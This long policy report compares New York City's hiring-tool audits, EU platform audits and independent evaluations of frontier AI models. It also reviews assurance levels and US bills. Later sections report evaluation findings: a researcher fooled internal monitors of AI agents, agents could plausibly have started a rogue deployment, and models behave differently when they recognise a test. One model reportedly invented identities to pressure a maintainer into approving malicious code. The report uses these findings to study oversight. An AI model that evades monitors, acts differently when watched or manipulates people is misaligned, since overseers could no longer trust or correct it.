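For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors often struggled to get the data they needed, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors pick favourable data. Sixteen interviews can't show how often that happens, but they help explain how a company can get a weak audit without breaking the rules.

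Gerchick and colleagues conducted the largest study of the audits themselves. Two of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team entered the results of 116 audits into a single dataset and checked each entry against the original report. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

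This result is compatible with the 96% from the earlier study. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. So one low ratio, especially for a small group, is weak evidence that a tool is biased. A low ratio that recurs year after year for a large group would be much stronger evidence.

Auditors also interpreted the calculation in different ways. The city's definition compares each group with the most-selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. Some auditors, for example, left groups out when they looked for the highest rate. Readers therefore can't safely compare ratios from different audits.

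### Missing, pooled and invented data

Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for most of them. The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity, so they leave those with missing data out of the calculation and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between:

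s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the rate for women would be 26.7% (40 ÷ 150) if the tool rejected all 50, and 60% (90 ÷ 150) if it selected them all. With the rate for men still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

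In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures indicate how low the ratios could have been, not how many tools discriminated.

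About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data was nearly worthless. In at least one audit, a random-number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the results didn't show how the tool treats real applicants. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Even historical data may have little to do with the employer that publishes it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rules may well allow this, but a JetBlue applicant who read the report would probably assume it described JetBlue's hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some published audits didn't come from New York, based on the mix of groups.

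Many reports lacked basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. The type of job was unclear in 62%, though employers don't have to give it. Employers often posted a new audit at the old one's web address, so the previous year's results disappeared. Only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023 had a matching report for 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and the researchers may have missed new reports from others.

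One auditor gave tools a "pass" against its own standards, even when the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. This may be because customers prefer lenient auditors, or because employers kept any failures private. The published reports aren't enough to tell which.

### How the city enforced the law

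DCWP normally handles matters such as consumer fraud and workers' sick leave, and it was poorly prepared to judge statistical audits. Mayuga, who then led the agency, told the City Council that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the agency had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

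In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published Report 2024-N-6, which called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's complaints line and rechecked some of DCWP's work.

DCWP found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

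The 17 findings are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Even if only half were actual violations, the city missed most of the problems in reports that anyone could read. Because the 32 companies came from published lists of employers with audits, neither review covered employers that had published nothing, including any that ignored the law completely.

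The review also casts doubt on whether few complaints meant few violations. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. It is also hard for applicants to complain, because an employer that ignores the law probably won't tell them that software rejected them. DCWP had made little use of its formal investigation procedures or the technical experts in the city's technology office.

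DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technical experts, and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods would have had trouble finding any. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit if employers expected it too.

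The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale, it also has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October 2026, describes a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

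These changes make an employer without an audit more likely to be caught. But the agency also has new work on prices, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots, which affects far more residents. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law, while the Comptroller described such actions as rare. It is unclear whether any employer has paid a fine for a missing or defective audit.

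### The yearly audit of very large platforms

The DSA regulates how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising, complaints and risks to the public. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

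The auditor assesses whether the platform complies with all the duties in the third chapter of the DSA, and with any commitments it has made under the EU's codes of conduct. Some duties, such as maintaining a searchable database of advertisements, are easy to check, but others require judgement. For example, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" that its service poses, such as risks to elections or children's wellbeing, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. Many of the duties involve algorithms, which platforms use to recommend posts, target advertisements and remove content.

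The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not try to influence the result. Article 37 also sets conditions for the auditor:

- It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterward.
- It must not have audited the platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years.
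- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

These rules are much stricter than New York's, but platforms still choose their own auditors. The limit on other services covers only work related to the audit, so a firm can sell tax advice to the platform it audits. The ten-year limit on keeping the same customer is also long, and even Gujarat's three-year limit didn't make its pollution auditors accurate.

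*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover for the platform. The auditor faces no comparable fine for a careless audit. But the Commission can ask the auditor for information about a suspected violation and fine it up to 1% of its turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer.

### How auditors reach an opinion

The Commission set out the audit method in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, published in February 2024. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing that means high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, the auditor considers how likely the platform is to break it, how well the platform's internal controls would prevent that, and how likely the audit is to miss a violation. The auditor needs more evidence where these risks are greater.

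The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The audit as a whole also gets one of these opinions, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. If an auditor examines 60 duties, a platform that breaks one gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaks 40, so anyone comparing platforms has to look at the conclusions on each duty.

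Audit results for EU platforms are hard to compare. Each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor must decide whether they are suitable. For a vague duty, such as taking reasonable measures against risks to children, two competent auditors could choose different criteria. One might check whether the platform has a documented process for reviewing the risk, while the other might also check whether children see less harmful content as a result.

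If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Within a month, the platform must adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information and details that could weaken its security. The Commission receives the complete versions, whereas an Illinois developer may redact even the copy of its audit report that goes to the state.

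### Platform audits and the Commission's own findings

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which is also one of the two most common auditors in New York hiring.

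Many of the first overall opinions were negative, so auditors were willing to record violations for the regulator and the public to see. But the number of negative opinions doesn't show whether auditors were lenient toward the platforms that paid them. One violation is enough to make an overall opinion negative, so positive opinions are hard to earn, and a negative opinion does a platform less harm when many of its competitors have one too. An auditor can report several minor breaches, such as an incomplete notice to users, and still be lenient about the duties that matter most to the platform's business.

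The Commission's investigations offer a partial check on the audits. It opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta between December 2023 and May 2024, before the first audits were due. By July 2024, without help from an audit, it had provisionally found its first set of violations: X's paid verification badge misled users, its advertisement database was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for them.

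The European Commission reached other provisional findings after the first audits came out. In May 2025, it objected to TikTok's database of advertisements, and TikTok later made binding commitments to improve it. In October 2025, it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get data, and that Meta's services made it too hard for users to report illegal content. The Commission was already investigating both companies before the audits, so these findings don't show that the auditors' reports prompted it to act.

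The auditors' conclusions are hard to compare directly with the Commission's. An audit covers a fixed period, and a platform may change its service before the Commission decides. Some of the first auditors also seem to have withheld a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which the DSA allows if the auditor explains why. An auditor has little to gain from contradicting the regulator in the middle of a case, but these are the duties on which the Commission's findings could have tested the auditor's opinion. The overall opinions don't help much either, because platforms the Commission never pursued could also get negative ones.

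The Commission can also use methods that an auditor might not. In July 2025, it provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products on its site. It relied partly on a mystery-shopping exercise, which found that shoppers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. Temu's first audit wasn't due until about two months later. An auditor who reviewed only Temu's risk assessment and internal controls might have reached a milder conclusion than one who checked the products on sale.

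### Comparing New York's audits with Europe's

| | New York City's hiring law | DSA platform audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with dozens of duties, including risk assessment |
| Limits on the auditor's ties to the customer | No employment relationship or financial interest during the audit | No related services for 12 months before and after; no contingent fee; ten-year limit |
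| Result | Ratios with no pass mark | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| After a bad result | The law requires no action | Recommendations, and a written response within a month |
| Where the report goes | A summary on the employer's website | The full report to regulators, and a redacted version to the public |
| Maximum fine for the customer | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | 6% of worldwide turnover |

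In New York, an employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would face a maximum penalty of just under $550,000 for the missing audit, while an EU platform with €50 billion in turnover could face one of €3 billion. The European Commission also supervises only a couple of dozen easily identified companies, whereas New York has thousands of employers that may or may not use a covered tool. Compliance with the duty to get an audit is therefore very likely higher in Europe.

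The European audits are also more informative, since they include reasons, recommendations and the platform's reply. This may be because the platforms are rich, the Commission can demand their records, and journalists and researchers read the reports closely, rather than because auditors face stricter rules. If New York applied Article 37's rules to a 200-person employer that rents its hiring software, the audit might cost more than the software, and the employer would probably stop using the tool or argue that the law didn't cover it.

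The evidence from New York and the EU doesn't show whether audits protect anyone. No study of Local Law 144 has compared applicants' chances at audited and unaudited employers, or before and after an audit. A rising impact ratio wouldn't show that audits helped, because the employer might have changed the data, the job or the mix of applicants. In the EU, a platform that fixes a fault after a negative audit opinion may have been responding to the Commission's investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity rather than to the auditor.

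The accuracy of the audits is also unknown. The Comptroller's staff could spot problems in New York's published summaries, but they didn't rerun the tools on the original applicants. Neither law requires the regulator to repeat a random sample of audits, the way the engineers repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, so there is no reliable estimate of how often an auditor reports compliance where a second auditor would find a violation.

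## What a compliance audit leaves untested

An audit can be honest, independent and accurate and still reveal little about how dangerous an AI system is. In Illinois, for example, the auditor will check whether a developer followed the framework it wrote, but won't have to judge whether that framework is adequate or test the model.

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Suppose a developer's framework makes a few promises about biological weapons. Before each release, staff will give the model 200 multiple-choice questions about viruses, and a senior executive will approve the result. If the model answers more than 95% correctly, staff will add safeguards. The new model scores 91%, the executive signs, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. The auditor finds the test log, the score and the signature, and correctly reports that the developer complied.

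Nobody has found out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. An attacker mostly needs help when laboratory work goes wrong, and multiple-choice questions don't measure whether the model can provide it. The developer picked the 95% threshold itself, and its staff tested the model without the search engine that users will have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, acknowledges that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only general knowledge of microbiology.

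A rival developer promises more. Its framework requires a pre-release trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The trial shows that the model barely helps, but staff finish it a week after release, so the auditor has to record a material deviation. The rival knows far more about its model but gets the worse audit report, so anyone comparing the two reports would trust the wrong company.

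A compliance auditor could record a report as published on time even if a reviewer who was free to judge its substance would find its conclusion inadequately supported. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's published case that risks from automated research were under control and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

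Compliance can depend on a scientific judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor without METR's expertise would probably have accepted the company's view.

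An auditor can likewise confirm that a developer runs software to monitor its internal AI agents and that someone reads the alerts, but neither these checks nor the company's policies show how hard the software is to defeat. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat such software. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because companies can read their written reasoning.

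Defenders of compliance audits can reply that good procedures make safe systems more likely, but a compliance auditor doesn't have to decide whether the procedures are good. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that examines both procedures and results, because each is incomplete evidence of quality. They rely on the plausible premise that procedures shape how a system behaves, and concede that testing it rigorously would take long studies in several fields.

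### Access, time and the version tested

An auditor with a broader scope still depends on the access the company provides. A tester who can use only the public version of a model may mistake the effects of its safeguards for the limits of its abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing a version without the safeguards to estimate the worst case. Testing some claims also requires access to the model's internal workings or permission to retrain it.

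Companies have many models besides the one they advertise, including research versions, partner previews and variants for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the best-behaved system and readers take the result as representative of the whole company. An internal model with access to the company's own code could pose a greater risk than the public chatbot that passed the audit.

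Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. But auditors who work beside a company's staff may befriend them and grow reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of technology law, calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

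Private records can still change the conclusions drawn from a public report. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

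A company can also withdraw access partway through an assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Computing records matter to auditors because a gap in them could point to an undisclosed model.

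Time limits how much of this access a tester can use. A team with three weeks to examine four kinds of risk has less than four working days for each, so it will probably run the tests it already has instead of designing new ones for the model. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use.

The version in use may also differ from the one the auditor tested. A developer can alter a system's behaviour without retraining the model, by changing its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Suppose an auditor finds that a filter blocks 99 of 100 dangerous requests, and the developer later relaxes it for business customers who complain about false alarms. The audit report is still accurate about the version tested, but the filter now lets through 20 of every 100 dangerous requests from those customers instead of 1.

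The faster models improve, the sooner a yearly audit goes out of date. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, scores rise nearly as much between yearly audits as they used to in two years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

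Restrictions on note-taking, which the Illinois act allows, make errors harder to catch. Suppose an auditor reads in a secure room that a model completed 31% of a set of hacking tasks, and three weeks later sees 13% in a memo to executives. Without notes, the auditor may not notice the discrepancy, and a colleague who never entered the room can't check. A colleague's review can also guard against conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

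### Redaction and the regulator's copy

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove from a report. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

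METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how far they have to rely on METR's judgement, although they can't use it to check that judgement. If METR hadn't been allowed to disclose the redactions, readers could have mistaken the remaining evidence for the whole case.

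Regulators who receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, as may happen in Illinois, could prosecute a breach the auditor reported but would struggle to spot one the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

### What the tests can't settle

Even with full access, auditors would have to rely on immature methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the lack of technical standards for evaluating dangerous abilities makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Krywko reported in September 2026 that auditors also have no agreed definition of a rigorous audit.

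Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test of this only because its developer trained it to do well on such tests.

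Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a tester sees at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, and one who makes a hundred has an 87% chance. Better instructions and tools can raise p, and at 10% the chance of seeing a success in ten attempts is 65%. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A tester who sees no success in 50 attempts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 6%, which may not be reassuring if an attacker can try a thousand times.

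The result of a safeguard test can depend on how long testers keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes its tests of safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the older model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the newer model's. A tester who gave up after an hour would have reported that the newer model's safeguards held.

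Older tests lose value as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If two models both solve nearly every task in a test, the results can't show which is more capable, or by how much.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such mentions are no longer visible in newer models.

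An evaluation can be nearly worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. In January 2026, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's published account of the model, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when they don't think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so a careful evaluator would want to sample ordinary use and also run deliberate tests.

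### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors require more evidence and rely less on the company's own statements. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time | Evidence and access | Conclusion it can support | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safeguards on and off; some internal information; the company's written statements | In three weeks of tests, no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
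| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to key systems' internals; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the release followed its rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
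| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 largely assumes the company is honest. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch a company that is careless or reports only its favourable results, but probably not one determined to commit fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment in technology that doesn't yet exist.

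The Illinois audit doesn't fit any of these levels. The auditor may read internal documents and interview staff, as AAL-2 calls for, but doesn't have to test a model, which even AAL-1 includes. Two audits under the same act could therefore deserve very different amounts of confidence, even if both reports said "substantially complied". The difference would be easier to see if auditors stated the level they reached.

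Cost is probably a smaller obstacle to an audit than access to the developer's records and staff. For a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. It may be much less willing to open its training records and let an outsider interview its engineers than to pay that amount.

### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit (tokens) from them. Most of its income comes from donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The same page lists tests of OpenAI's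 GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

METR's terms varied considerably during 2026, even with the same company:

| Work | What METR could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI | Could redact its own information, or withdraw before approving its use without anyone announcing it; couldn't veto the public report |
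| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |

The pilot's terms come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very robust. The deeper access let METR set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier reports needed. Because METR assessed companies instead of single models, it could also consider systems the public had never used.

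METR stands by its conclusions but was unusually frank about the compromises it had made. It depends on good relations with developers, so it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that worries about losing access may judge more claims to be weak.

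Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made minor changes to the review in the table's second row, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after feedback from Anthropic, but did not alter their conclusions. Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require redactions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that it won't redact findings merely because they are unfavourable.

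Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants. Developers have given it early versions of models before release, and its findings often reach the public through the developer's report on the model. These findings can be unflattering, as in 2025, when Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. But readers of such a report usually see the developer's summary and can't tell how much the evaluator would have added.

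Taxpayers fund government institutes, so a developer can't threaten to hire another tester. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. Bot Mutiny reports that in one UK test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Institutes publish some results themselves, but other results appear only in developers' reports. An institute that depends on a developer's consent can also lose access, unlike the EU's AI Office, which can demand access by law.

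### Why developers restrict access

Developers fear that their secrets will reach competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The risk is greater when one evaluator works with several developers. Other industries manage this risk with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a code name.

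Security is another good reason for caution. A thief could use stolen model weights without any of the developer's safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Specialised hardware may eventually let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their tests to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that no customers used. Privacy law and export controls can also limit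 what a developer may show, or to whom, and better hardware won't remove all of these limits.

The Frontier Model Forum also objects on practical grounds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of staff time and computing, that few organisations can do it well, and that a company's own staff know its systems best. It describes developers as choosing when to involve assessors, and how deeply, based on what is most likely to produce useful results. This is partly reasonable, because a reviewer who sees a test design early can still improve it. But a developer that controls the timing can also wait to bring in the reviewer until two weeks before a release it does not intend to delay.

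Cotra thinks evaluators should counter secrecy by publishing as much of their evidence as possible, not just their conclusions. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, scientists outside the industry could challenge those methods, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as METR can. That much openness is probably easier for a single incident than for a study of how fast a company's models are improving, where the most informative evidence may also be what competitors most want to see.

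## Legal ways to secure evaluation quality

Lawmakers who want better evaluations have eight main options. They can license testers and discipline bad ones, assign testers to companies, pay them from a common fund, repeat some of their tests, make them liable for careless reports, require fuller publication, protect researchers who test without an invitation, or have the government do the testing. Financial auditing provides the best evidence on licensing and discipline, because the United States began inspecting auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001.

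### Audit reform after Enron

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Accounting firms then mostly regulated themselves by reviewing one another's procedures. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron went bankrupt.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended self-policing for firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges:

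- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers and inspects the firms. It can fine them, bar individual accountants or revoke a firm's registration. A levy on listed companies pays for most of its work.
- An audit firm may no longer sell bookkeeping, internal audit and several other services to a company it audits.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
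- A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's executives, hires and pays the auditor.

The act added supervision but left the central conflict of interest in place, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other audit firms at least every three years. They pick some audits, read the files and question the staff.

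Several studies suggest that the inspections help. Some countries have refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors the board could not inspect. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that after inspectors criticised a firm's work on clients' controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the inspections had begun.

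None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and the last one measures trust rather than accuracy. In 2024, inspectors still reported serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% the year before. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose risky ones. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence, not that the accounts were false. Supervision seems to have improved audits moderately, but not enough to make them reliably good.

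An AI regulator would start in a weaker position. In 2003, the board could adopt the accounting profession's existing standards and recruit from thousands of experienced auditors, but AI testing has no such standards or workforce.

### The proposals in December 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the IVO would have checked whether a developer complied with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate. The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should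 Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

In July, the same two members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill has two levels of outside checking. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether their precautions are good enough, a question an Illinois auditor can leave out.

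CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support in September, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but the details below come from the July text.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would do the testing |
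|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June; the FRONTIER Act followed it | Licensed IVOs, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised, not passed | Yearly auditors, and licensed IVOs for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | A federal regulator would have to approve advanced models before release |
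| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
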